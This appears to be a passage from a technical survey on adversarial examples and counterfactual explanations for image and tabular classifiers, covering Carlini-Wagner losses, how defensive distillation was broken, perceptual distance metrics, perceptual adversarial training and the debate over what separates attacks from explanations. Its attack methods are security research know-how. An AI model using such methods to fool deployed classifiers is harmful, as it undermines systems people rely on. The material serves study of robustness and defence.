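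The 3.22 in the last row leaves out the 56% of cases in which the attack failed, so it is not a good result. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, which is true only among the losses that always succeeded. It produced changes 25% larger than those from the logit margin.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the shape of the probability curve. Between an image and its adversarial version, the logits change almost linearly, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first. The search needs an enormous c, the weight on the output term, to make progress on the flat part, but once the curve steepens, that c makes the output term far outweigh the input distance. When the output term was the target probability's shortfall from 0.5, the average c was a million. Carlini and Wagner explain the failure of cross-entropy the same way, but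 the explanation fits less well because the logarithm keeps the slope steep even when the probability is tiny.

The choice of output loss also affected whether a defence appeared to work. Defensive distillation trains a network to have much larger logits. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the logits' average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. The probabilities are then so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds their gradient to zero, and an attack that relies on that gradient can't make progress. The defence's developers had reported that attack success on digits fell from 91% to 0.5%. Using the logit margin as the loss, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.2, compared with 1.76 for an undefended network. An older attack that had failed against the defence also succeeded once they replaced its cross-entropy loss.

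### When an explanation method and an attack agree

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out when Wachter's method and Carlini and Wagner's attack return the same input. They assume that the score is linear near the original input, f(x) = w·x + b, and that both methods use L2 distance. Wachter's method has squared error to a target score s, and the attack has the logit margin. Their weight multiplies the input distance instead of the output loss, so it appears below as μ, which equals 1/λ. With m = s − f(x), the two changes are

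Wachter's method: v = m/(μ + ‖w‖²) · w

Carlini and Wagner's attack: v = c · w

Both changes point along the weight vector, so only their lengths can differ. They become equal if μ shrinks to zero and c = m/‖w‖². A 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues gave a finite value for the weight, but the published version uses this limit instead. For the one-feature applicant, w and m are both 1 when the target is 0, so the first formula gives λ/(1 + λ), as in the table.

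The formula for the attack holds only until the label flips, because the margin loss is zero after that and a larger c has no further effect. An exact match that also changes the decision therefore requires a target score on the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues state this condition for DeepFool, an attack that solves the linear problem repeatedly, but it also applies to the logit margin.

For other settings they prove an upper bound on the distance between the two answers:

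‖x_Wachter − x_attack‖ ≤ ‖(m/μ)(I − wwᵀ/(μ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖

Here I is the identity matrix. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the bound is smaller for people whose score is already near the target. But the bound can be very loose. If m, c and the length of w are all 1, and μ is 0.01, the two answers are 0.01 apart, but the bound is 99 when there are two or more features. As μ shrinks, the answers converge and the bound grows without limit.

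In experiments on data about income, bail and credit, the measured distances never exceeded the bounds. Pawelczyk and colleagues also ranked the features by how much each method changed them and correlated the rankings. Wachter's method and Carlini and Wagner's attack agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.88 to 0.98. C-CHVAE, an explanation method that keeps its results realistic by searching inside a generative model of the data, agreed less well with Carlini and Wagner's attack (0.52 to 0.86) than with an attack that also searches inside a generative model (0.90 to 1.00). Whether methods stayed close to the data evidently affected their agreement more than whether they were designed to explain a model or attack it. Some of the highest agreement was inevitable, though, because C-CHVAE and the second attack shared one generative model.

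These results don't cover Wachter's method with its original L1 distance. The proof allows for scaling each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), but not for replacing L2 with L1, because the smallest L1 change usually alters only one feature.

### Safety margins and retrained models

The closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so a slight change to the model can invalidate it. A loan applicant may need a year to get the raise the bank suggested, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. The applicant from the start has a score of 0.3, needs 0.5, and gains 0.04 for every extra €1,000 of salary. Suppose retrained models give scores that follow a bell curve around the old score, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

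| Raise | Score from the old model | Chance that a retrained model approves her |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | 0.50 | 50% |
| €6,250 | 0.55 | 84% |
| €7,500 | 0.60 | 98% |

The first extra €1,250 raises the applicant's chance of approval by 34 percentage points, and the second raises it by only 14. For a linear score, a margin of κ (kappa) increases the input distance by κ divided by the dual norm of the weights, so doubling the margin doubles that increase.

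Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a test by Faisal Hamman and colleagues for whether a counterfactual is likely to survive retraining. It samples k points near the counterfactual x′ and calculates

R̂ = (1/k) Σ (f(xᵢ) − |f(x′) − f(xᵢ)|)

The counterfactual passes if R̂ is at least a threshold τ. R̂ cannot exceed the counterfactual's own score, and any sampled point with a lower score lowers R̂. If approval requires a score of 0.5, a counterfactual exactly on the boundary therefore fails for every τ above 0.5.

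Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They assume that retrained models on average give each input the same score as the old model, that these scores vary little between retrained models when the input is realistic, and that no score changes faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. Under these assumptions and a further technical one, the new score is very unlikely to fall far below a stricter version of R̂, which subtracts the largest possible change in score between x′ and each sampled point. Nobody knows the maximum rate needed to calculate that change, so in practice people use R̂. Because R̂ is never lower than the stricter version, a counterfactual can pass the test without meeting the condition for the guarantee.

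The assumption about averages would fail if the bank tightened its lending rules and every score dropped. Xu and Wu prove a guarantee without it, but the guaranteed score falls as the expected difference between the old and new models grows. Their paper is theoretical, and for the trade-off between the effort a change requires and the risk that retraining invalidates it, they cite theory and experiments by Kaivalya Rawal and colleagues.

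An adversarial example built on one model may not fool another. To make transfer more likely, Carlini and Wagner searched until the target class's logit exceeded every other by κ. They trained two digit classifiers, each on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that fooled both rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. At that margin, the network used to build the example assigns the target class almost 500 million times the probability of any other class. Against a distilled network, the attack needed κ = 40. Logits have no common scale, so the same κ can be a much larger margin for one network than for another.

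### When the output is a number

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a rent, and has no decision boundary. Any change in the prediction is technically a different output, so someone has to decide how large a change must be to count.

Suppose a model predicts a rent of €900 for a flat. A new kitchen costing €17,000 would raise the prediction to €980, and a balcony costing €20,000 would raise it to €1,050. If the landlord wants at least €950, the kitchen is the cheaper option, but if she wants at least €1,000, she needs the balcony. However, squared error to a target of exactly €1,000 is lower for the kitchen, which falls €20 short, than for the balcony, which exceeds the target by €50. Recording rents in cents would also multiply the squared error by 10,000, so λ would have to be 10,000 times smaller to give the same answer.

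Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, let the user specify an interval of acceptable outputs. The output distance is zero if the output falls inside the interval, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearest acceptable value. If the interval is "at least €1,000", the balcony has an output distance of zero and the kitchen has a distance of 20. The same definition works for classification, with an interval such as 0.5 to 1 for the probability of approval. They reviewed earlier methods that work with any type of model and found only one that could handle regression.

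### Keeping the two distances separate

Even with a sensible output distance, a weighted sum can fail to select reasonable options. If the landlord's input distance is the cost in thousands of euros, doing nothing scores 100λ, the kitchen 17 + 20λ and the balcony 20. The kitchen beats doing nothing only if λ is above 0.21 and beats the balcony only if λ is below 0.15, so it is never selected. A landlord with €17,000 to spend might well want to know about it.

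Dandl and colleagues avoid λ by minimising four quantities separately: the output distance, the Gower distance from the original input, the number of changed features, and the Gower distance to the nearest example in the data. Their method returns an approximate Pareto set, which contains each candidate for which no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A genetic algorithm searches for this set by repeatedly combining and altering candidates and keeping the best, favouring candidates that change different features. The R package *counterfactuals* includes the method, and according to its documentation (*counterfactuals* (2023)), users can weight the objectives after seeing the options.

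Dandl and colleagues tried the method on a 22-year-old woman in a German credit dataset, to whom a model gave a 0.41 probability of being a good risk. They asked for a probability of at least 0.5 and penalised candidates below it. The method returned 136 candidates, but only 82 reached 0.5. A change too small to alter the decision can still be in the Pareto set because it is smaller than the changes that do alter it. The woman would still have to choose among the 82 successful candidates. All of them shortened the loan, and 86% also reduced the amount, while the rest left it unchanged.

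Another approach is to rank the objectives and optimise them in order, for example by requiring the right output before reducing the input distance. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) describes this as an alternative to weights, which are hard to choose when objectives have different scales, and rejects genetic algorithms as too slow. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) combines a ranking with a genetic algorithm. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) notes that genetic algorithms can also miss part of the true Pareto set. MAPOCAM guarantees Pareto-optimal answers, but in a test in *P²CE* (2026) it took 100 seconds on a neural network trained on one dataset, while the paper's own method took less than one second.

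## Whether image distances match human sight

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually treat a small norm as a stand-in for imperceptibility. In Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, the assumption splits into two claims:

- A small norm is *necessary* for similarity if every image that looks like the original lies within the perturbation budget.
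- A small norm is *sufficient* for similarity if every image within the budget looks like the original.

If the first claim is false, a budget leaves out changes that people would overlook, and a defence designed for that budget may not stop them. If the second is false, the budget lets in images that people see as different. Adversarial training could then teach a model to label images differently from how people do.

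### Similar pictures that lie far apart

Two images can look the same to a person and still be far apart in L2 distance. If an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. A viewer sees the same stripes, but for images the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the L2 distance between the two is 55.4, the maximum possible.

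Something similar is true of ordinary photographs. Sharif and colleagues compared photographs of a dog and a horse with slightly rotated and shifted copies. In each copy, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, about 32 times the usual budget of 0.5, and the largest change to a single value was at least 0.87, about 28 times the usual budget of 8/255.

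Those two photographs came from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), in which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested how well classifiers cope with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the classifier as correct only if it labeled every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

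An attacker can do this without access to the model's gradient by trying a short list of rotations and shifts. Following the gradient worked much worse than trying every combination, because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and position vary. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised the ImageNet figure only to 34%. Engstrom and colleagues raised it to 56% by training on the worst of ten random versions of each image and letting the classifier vote over several randomly moved copies of the input. They also found that making a classifier robust to pixel changes did not make it robust to rotations and shifts, and that combining the two kinds of attack lowered accuracy further.

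Anyone comparing a photograph with a copy rotated by 30 degrees would notice the difference, although the animal is just as easy to recognise. The larger rotations therefore show that pictures with the same content can be far apart, but only the smallest shifts support the claim about imperceptibility.

Smooth warps are harder to spot. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives every pixel of the new image a small displacement, which determines where in the original its colour comes from. If that point falls between pixels, the program blends the four nearest. The search minimises a margin loss plus a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements, so the image bends smoothly instead of breaking up. The penalty is zero when every pixel moves by the same amount, so a shifted image has a distance of zero from the original, which even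 a semi-metric would not allow between different images.

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original image and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgments, people chose the warped image 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell which was which. They may still have noticed differences between the images, since they were asked only about realism.

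The warps also got past defences trained on L-infinity attacks. Against those defences on handwritten digits, two pixel-based attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time, while the warps succeeded 28% to 50% of the time. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) fooled networks on digits and ImageNet photographs with another method, which deforms the image in small steps.

### Close pictures that look different

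Sharif and colleagues tested the second claim on 399 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant saw 25 images, one at a time, and chose the best of ten labels for each. The study used labels because asking people directly how similar two images are is unreliable, since images can be alike in many ways. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount to fool both the network and people. If the third group chose the wrong labels, keeping the norm of the change small had not kept the images similar.

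They ran the test once for each of three norms. The last three columns give the average share of correct labels.

| Norm | Images | Participants | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 75 handwritten digits | 201 | 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | 99 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
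| L-infinity | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | 99 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the research team made the digits for the third group by hand in a photo editor, with live feedback from the network. Changing about 35 pixels made nearly everyone read a different digit with some confidence (4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5), so these edits changed the true label. For the photographs, a program steered the changes towards a high or low score for structural similarity, a measure explained below. People who saw the low-scoring photographs made many more mistakes and felt less sure of their answers.

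These results show that the second claim fails at the budgets tested, but some of those budgets were large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual budget for CIFAR-10 today, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted upper limit for L2 in earlier work and chose 6 by experiment. They accept that a smaller budget might make it impossible to fool people, but add that it might also make it impossible to fool the network. The L0 result is the strongest because earlier attacks had changed a similar share of pixels.

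Labels are also a coarse test of what people see. The second group read 97% of the altered digits correctly, but they may still have noticed stray dots. To find out when a change becomes visible, researchers have to ask people whether they can see it.

### When people first notice a change

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked at why other researchers used pixel norms. Of 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured attacks with a pixel norm, and each had more than 100 citations. About half of the 27 used the norm because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that it matches human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

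For their own experiment, they recruited 68 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels square, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time. Workers submitted the image as soon as it looked different from the original, and could step back to check. Every worker did this for ten kinds of change to each photograph. Four extra trials, in which the image suddenly became very noisy at step 20, caught workers who clicked through without looking. The analysis uses only the answers of the 42 workers who passed all four.

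The clever part of the design is a test that covers every Lp norm at once. In eight of the ten kinds of change, each step moves s chosen colour values by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. After a steps, the change has the size

‖v‖p = a · s^(1/p)

Two changes that affect the same number of values therefore have the same size after the same number of steps, whatever p is. If some Lp norm matched human sight, people would notice both at the same step. A change that affects more values should also become visible sooner, or at least no later. Neither prediction held:

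| Photograph | Change | Colour values changed | Median step at which people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | Red values scattered at random | 288 | 62 |
| Panda | All three colour values of 96 random pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Red values of 288 random pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | A large central square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

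All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. People look at eyes, so they notice changes there early. Sen and colleagues suspect the central square was easy to spot because its edge stood out against the black-and-white panda. An Lp norm cannot reflect either effect because it ignores where the changed values are and what surrounds them.

Some of the mismatches were large. People first noticed a standard gradient attack on the panda at a median L1 size of about 1,069,000, roughly 120 times the median of about 8,900 at which they first noticed the 96 scattered pixels.

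Sen and colleagues also tested which measure comes closest to human sight. They divided each distance by the distance from the original photograph to an all-black image, then compared how much the results varied across all the just-noticeable images. The L3 norm had the least spread, ahead of L1, L2, L-infinity and three alternatives to pixel norms. The ranking should be treated with some caution because the criterion favours measures that give small numbers. A measure that gives 0.01 for one just-noticeable image and 0.1 for another has less spread than one that gives 0.5 and 0.6, even though the first two values differ by a factor of ten. The experiment also left out shifts, rotations and warps, on which every pixel norm, including L3, would do worse.

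### Distances that take position and structure into account

The alternatives they tested come from three families, and each one repairs a different fault of the pixel norms.

**Wasserstein distance**, also called earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to rearrange the brightness in one image to match another, where work is the amount of brightness moved times the distance it travels. If a row of black pixels contains a single white one, moving the white pixel by one place or by twenty gives the same L1 distance (2), the same L2 distance (1.41) and the same L-infinity distance (1). The Wasserstein distance is 1 in the first case and 20 in the second, so a small shift gives a small distance. But moving one white dot by ten pixels gives the same Wasserstein distance as moving ten dots by one pixel each, and there is no obvious reason why a viewer should find those two changes equally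 visible.

In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the Wasserstein distance had to be much larger for people to notice a change to the whole cat photograph than a change in a small rectangle. This is weak evidence against Wasserstein distance for images in general, because their formula treats each image as a histogram along a single number line. It therefore does not measure movement across the two-dimensional picture, and measuring that movement is the main reason to use the distance.

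**Structural similarity** (SSIM) was designed to measure how much compression degrades an image. It compares small patches of the two images and multiplies three terms:

SSIM = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] · [2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²)] · [cov / (σσ′)]

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightnesses of the two patches, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and cov is their covariance. (The full formula adds small constants to prevent division by zero.) The terms compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and identical patches score 1. If a patch has stripes of brightness 80 and 120, brightening every pixel by 10 leaves the contrast and pattern unchanged and lowers the score only to 0.995. A change in lighting can therefore have little effect on the score even when it adds up to a large L2 distance.

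But if the stripes are one pixel wide and move by one pixel, the pattern reverses and the score drops to about −1, the lowest possible. So SSIM, like the pixel norms, handles shifts poorly. Sharif and colleagues measured a score of only 0.36 for the slightly rotated horse. They also swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, and the result scored 0.95 against the original, while the original with random noise added scored 0.87. A high SSIM is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

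SSIM still carries some information that L2 lacks. In the L2 study described above, both sets of altered photographs were at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals, but people labelled 89% of the high-SSIM set correctly and only 57% of the low-SSIM set.

**Learned perceptual metrics** compare how a neural network responds to the two images. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

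1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to length 1, so that only their relative sizes count.
3. Divide the activations in each layer by the square root of the number of positions, so that layers with many positions do not dominate.
4. Join the results into one long vector, φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the two vectors:

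d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Zhang and colleagues also learned weights for the activations from human similarity judgments. They found that the distance matches human vision well even without these weights, which Laidlaw and colleagues leave out.

To check the metric on adversarial examples, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then an altered version for one second, or the same two images in the opposite order. They then asked whether the two images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three budgets each. When the two images were identical, people called them different 4.1% of the time.

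An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with the early image classifier AlexNet, correlated strongly with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94). Even a network with random weights matched human detection better than L2 did. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it is a much weaker guide to whether people will notice the change to a single image. An attacker can also pick the images on which the metric is most wrong.

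The third alternative that Sen and colleagues tested was also a network distance, and it performed worst. It used only the last hidden layer of a different classifier, Inception V3, without the scaling steps, so the result does not directly apply to LPIPS.

### Training against a learned metric

If LPIPS gives similar distances to changes that people notice equally often, a single LPIPS budget could cover many types of attack at once. Laidlaw and colleagues built a defence on this idea and called it perceptual adversarial training (PAT). It works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attack during training may make any change within an LPIPS budget:

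min over models of E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of loss(f(x′), y) ]

The inner part searches for the most damaging image within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the model to classify such images correctly on average. One version of PAT computes the LPIPS distance with AlexNet, while the other uses the network being trained, so the metric changes as the network learns.

They tested the models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against five attacks that PAT had not used. Two were the usual L-infinity and L2 attacks. The others warped the image, changed its colours, or altered the frequency components that JPEG compression stores. They took the budgets from the study of human viewers, and people noticed the five attacks about equally often, so the comparison is fairer than one between arbitrary budgets. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

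| Training | Unaltered | Warps | Colours | JPEG | L2 | L-infinity | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT with AlexNet | 75.7 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 46.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
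| PAT with its own network | 72.6 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

The "all five" column gives the share of images that a model classified correctly under all five attacks. The better version of PAT scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for the best of the other models. Most of the gain came from attacks that warp the image or change its colours. Against L2 attacks, L2 training did as well as either version of PAT, or slightly better.

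On CIFAR-10, the version with AlexNet classified 27.8% of images correctly under all four attacks tested. A model trained on the strongest of the four attacks for each image classified only 21.4% correctly, even though its training covered all four attacks and took four times as long. But it was more accurate on unaltered images, at 84.0% compared with 71.6% for the AlexNet version.

The last column of the ImageNet-100 table shows results for a strong attack that Laidlaw and colleagues wrote to search within the LPIPS budget itself. It reduced the best model to 2.4% accuracy. PAT therefore gives useful protection against the five other attacks but doesn't make the model robust to every change within its own budget. Nearly every image that was vulnerable to L2 attacks or warps was also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack, which helps explain why training against the LPIPS attack gives some protection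 against the others. Attacks that people can plainly see, such as a bright sticker on an object, mostly fall outside the budget.

### When the metric is itself a target

A learned metric is a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples. An attacker might find an image that looks very different from the original but produces almost the same activations. There may also be images that look the same as the original but produce very different activations, and a defence built on the metric would not cover them.

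One of the attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how the first problem can arise. Close to a given image, a small change v alters the activations by about Jv, where J lists how fast each activation changes with each colour value. The LPIPS size of the change is then ‖Jv‖₂. This is a Mahalanobis distance in which the network's sensitivities do the job of the covariance in the data. The best attack step is proportional to

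(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the classifier's loss. Under plain L2, the best step would follow g itself. The extra factor makes the step larger in directions to which the metric hardly responds. Suppose two pixels affect the classifier equally, but the metric is ten times less sensitive to the second. The best step then changes the second pixel a hundred times as much as the first. If people can see both pixels equally well, the attacker gets a visible change at a low LPIPS cost.

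In the viewer study, the two LPIPS attacks were among the seven that produced the correlation of 0.94, so the metric did not fail completely under attacks that search within an LPIPS budget. But those attacks were designed to find the classifier's mistakes, and exploited the metric's blind spots only incidentally. A direct test would hold the LPIPS distance fixed and search for the image that people find most different from the original.

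The experiment by Sen and colleagues provides some evidence of the second problem. On the macaw photograph, people began to notice randomly scattered red dots at a median network distance of 1.8, and a gradient attack at a median of 13.6. The attack had targeted Inception V3, the same network used to compute the distance, and a barely visible change moved that network's activations more than seven times as far as equally visible dots did. A budget of 1.8 would have excluded the attack even though it was no easier to see. Sen and colleagues present this only as a mismatch with human perception, but one would also expect it if attacking a classifier disturbs any metric built from it.

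One way to answer the objection is to limit how fast the metric can change. Suppose developers design the network so that an L2 change of size ε never moves φ by more than Kε. By the triangle inequality, for every change v of that size,

|d(x, x′ + v) − d(x, x′)| ≤ ‖φ(x′ + v) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ Kε

With K = 1, if two images are 3 apart, an attacker who can alter one of them by 0.5 cannot bring them closer than 2.5. This guarantee is certified because it holds for every possible change of that size, not only those that somebody has tried.

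The guarantee makes a metric stable, but it doesn't make the metric agree with human judgments of similarity. Plain L2 distance already satisfies it with K = 1, even though images close in L2 can look different and images far apart in L2 can look alike. The guarantee also depends on the L2 size of the attacker's change, so it means little when the attacker shifts an image by one pixel, which can be a very large change in L2.

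Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they attack the metric while it learns and train it to give attacked images the same distances as before the attack. This gives the network more freedom to fit human judgments than a strict limit on its rate of change, but it doesn't guarantee that the metric will withstand stronger or different attacks. Only a comparison with human judgments can show whether either approach makes the metric more accurate as well as more stable.

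### Lower learned distances under capped L1 attacks

An attacker with an L1 budget can put most of the change into a few colour values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat capped the change to any single value while keeping the L1 budget the same. They ran three existing attacks on six combinations of classifier and dataset, and all the classifiers were ordinarily trained.

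In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its success rate under some cap of 32/255 or lower. The typical largest change fell by about 80%, and the change spread over nearly three times as many values. (The count is ‖v‖₁²/‖v‖₂², which equals k for a change spread evenly over k values.) However, the cap has to apply throughout the search. When one attack ran without a cap and the result was trimmed afterwards, its success rate was 88 percentage points lower.

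For one ImageNet classifier, they also measured the results with two learned image distances, LPIPS and DISTS. The table gives the medians with and without the cap.

| Attack | Cap | Success rate | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.4% → 85.5% | 0.0155 → 0.0049 | 0.0194 → 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6% → 83.7% | 0.0098 → 0.0073 | 0.0126 → 0.0104 |
| FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 90.1% → 88.6% | 0.0041 → 0.0025 | 0.0065 → 0.0044 |

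Both distances also fell when the comparison used only images on which the attack succeeded both with and without the cap. Shirian and colleagues conclude that the cap reduces measured distortion. They had no human viewers look at the images, and they state that the result does not establish "human imperceptibility".

The panda experiment suggests that LPIPS and DISTS moved in the right direction here. A gradient attack spread over the picture became noticeable at an L1 size about 120 times that of scattered pixels, so spreading a fixed total over more values probably makes the change harder to see. But the uncapped attacks may already have been faint. Their L1 budget of 20 equals 5,100 on the 0-to-255 scale, below the roughly 8,900 at which scattered pixels on the panda became noticeable. This comparison is rough because the images and the pattern of changes were different. If it holds,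 many viewers would have missed the change even without the cap, and the drop in LPIPS would have made no difference to them.

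## Changes of meaning that a fixed radius cannot track

People can notice that a picture has changed and still give it the same label. So even a distance that predicted exactly which changes people notice would not determine whether the correct label had changed. That question is central to a dispute about how adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations, since the same search can find both.

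### What separates an attack from an explanation

Wachter and colleagues regarded adversarial examples as counterfactuals but gave two reasons why the image attacks of the time did not work as explanations. The attacks used unsuitable distances, which favoured tiny changes to many pixels over larger changes to a few. The altered images also lay outside the space of real images, so in Lewis's terms they did not describe possible worlds.

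Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They cite an attack by Jiawei Su and colleagues that often changes a network's classification by altering a single pixel. The change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial examples can also belong to possible worlds, since attackers have printed altered images and fooled networks that received them through cheap cameras. Browne and Swift conclude that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are mathematically the same and differ in what their features mean to people, who understand a feature like income but learn little from the redness of one pixel.

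They think explaining an image classifier would require searching over features that people can name. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the network would have labelled the picture "car". They admit that researchers cannot yet find such units reliably. One unit that researchers have examined, for example, responds to cats and foxes but also to cars.

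Verma and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations because their aims differ. Attackers want imperceptible changes, while explanation writers want sparse, plausible and actionable ones.

Freiesleben answers that aims vary with the user. An applicant might want a counterfactual in order to deceive the bank, and an attacker might want a realistic input because it attracts less attention. He also doubts that the meaning of the features can be the whole difference. Researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images, and others have developed attacks on tables of meaningful features, by changing the ones that experts consider irrelevant. His own criterion is the true label. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual can be right or wrong. (He treats the requirement that a counterfactual be the closest one as a lesser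 difference.)

### A classifier that is never wrong

To support the criterion, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one. Starting from a 3, the search might still return a 9 that looks much like it, and that 9 is a good counterfactual. It is not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. Since this classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, the two cannot be the same thing.

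In Freiesleben's example, the closest image with a different output is probably ambiguous rather than a clear 9. People cannot agree on some of the images between a clear 3 and a clear 9, and the classifier has to output a digit for those too. The argument still holds, because an image without a true label cannot be misclassified. But the counterfactual is less informative than Freiesleben's 9, because it only shows where the classifier happens to switch.

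A more serious objection is that the argument depends on how one defines an adversarial example. Browne and Swift define it as the closest input with a different output, so the 9 qualifies. Freiesleben replies that nobody would call a correctly classified input an attack, but Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", comes close to doing so in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He counts any input that an attacker intends the model to get wrong, whether or not the attack works, because otherwise every model would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples by definition. The perfect classifier can then face adversarial examples and get them all right. They still differ from counterfactuals, but the difference is now the attacker's intention, and Freiesleben wanted a criterion that did not depend on anyone's intentions.

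Under both definitions, an attack succeeds only if the model's output differs from the correct answer. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed when methods from the two fields return the same input, but their results do not cover whether the model is right about that input.

The criterion is hardest to apply to the loan. According to Browne and Swift, a loan decision has no independent correct answer because it creates the fact that it appears to predict, whereas a prediction that a picture shows a tennis ball can be true or false. A bank could use repayment as the true label, but it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben accepts that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests instead that the output is wrong if it changes because of a feature with no causal influence on the outcome, such as the number of pets. This requires at least part of a causal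 model, which is hard to obtain, and he suspects that causal models may be the wrong tool for individual pixels.

### Carrying a label to nearby inputs

If success depends on the true label, the input distance should stay small while the true label holds and grow when it changes. Goodfellow says the perturbation budget was originally meant to do this. Having people label every image an attack produces is slow and expensive, so researchers start from a labelled image and assume that everything within the budget has the same label. He wants the budget to be as large as that assumption allows, so that a test covers as many inputs as possible. He calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes invisible.

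To compare norms for this purpose, he searched a set of handwritten digits for the closest pair from different classes under each norm. He left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then compared these pairs with a pair made up of a 4 and a noisy copy of it.

| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, closest under L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest under L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
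| 4 and 9, closest under L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest under L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with random noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Under L0 and L1, the noisy 4 is further from the original than the digits in any other pair are from each other. Under L2, this is true for three of the four other pairs. The noisy 4 is clearly closer only under L-infinity, where its distance is 0.3, compared with at least 0.76 for the other pairs. According to Goodfellow, this is because an L-infinity budget stops an attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels, which is how one erases or adds a stroke.

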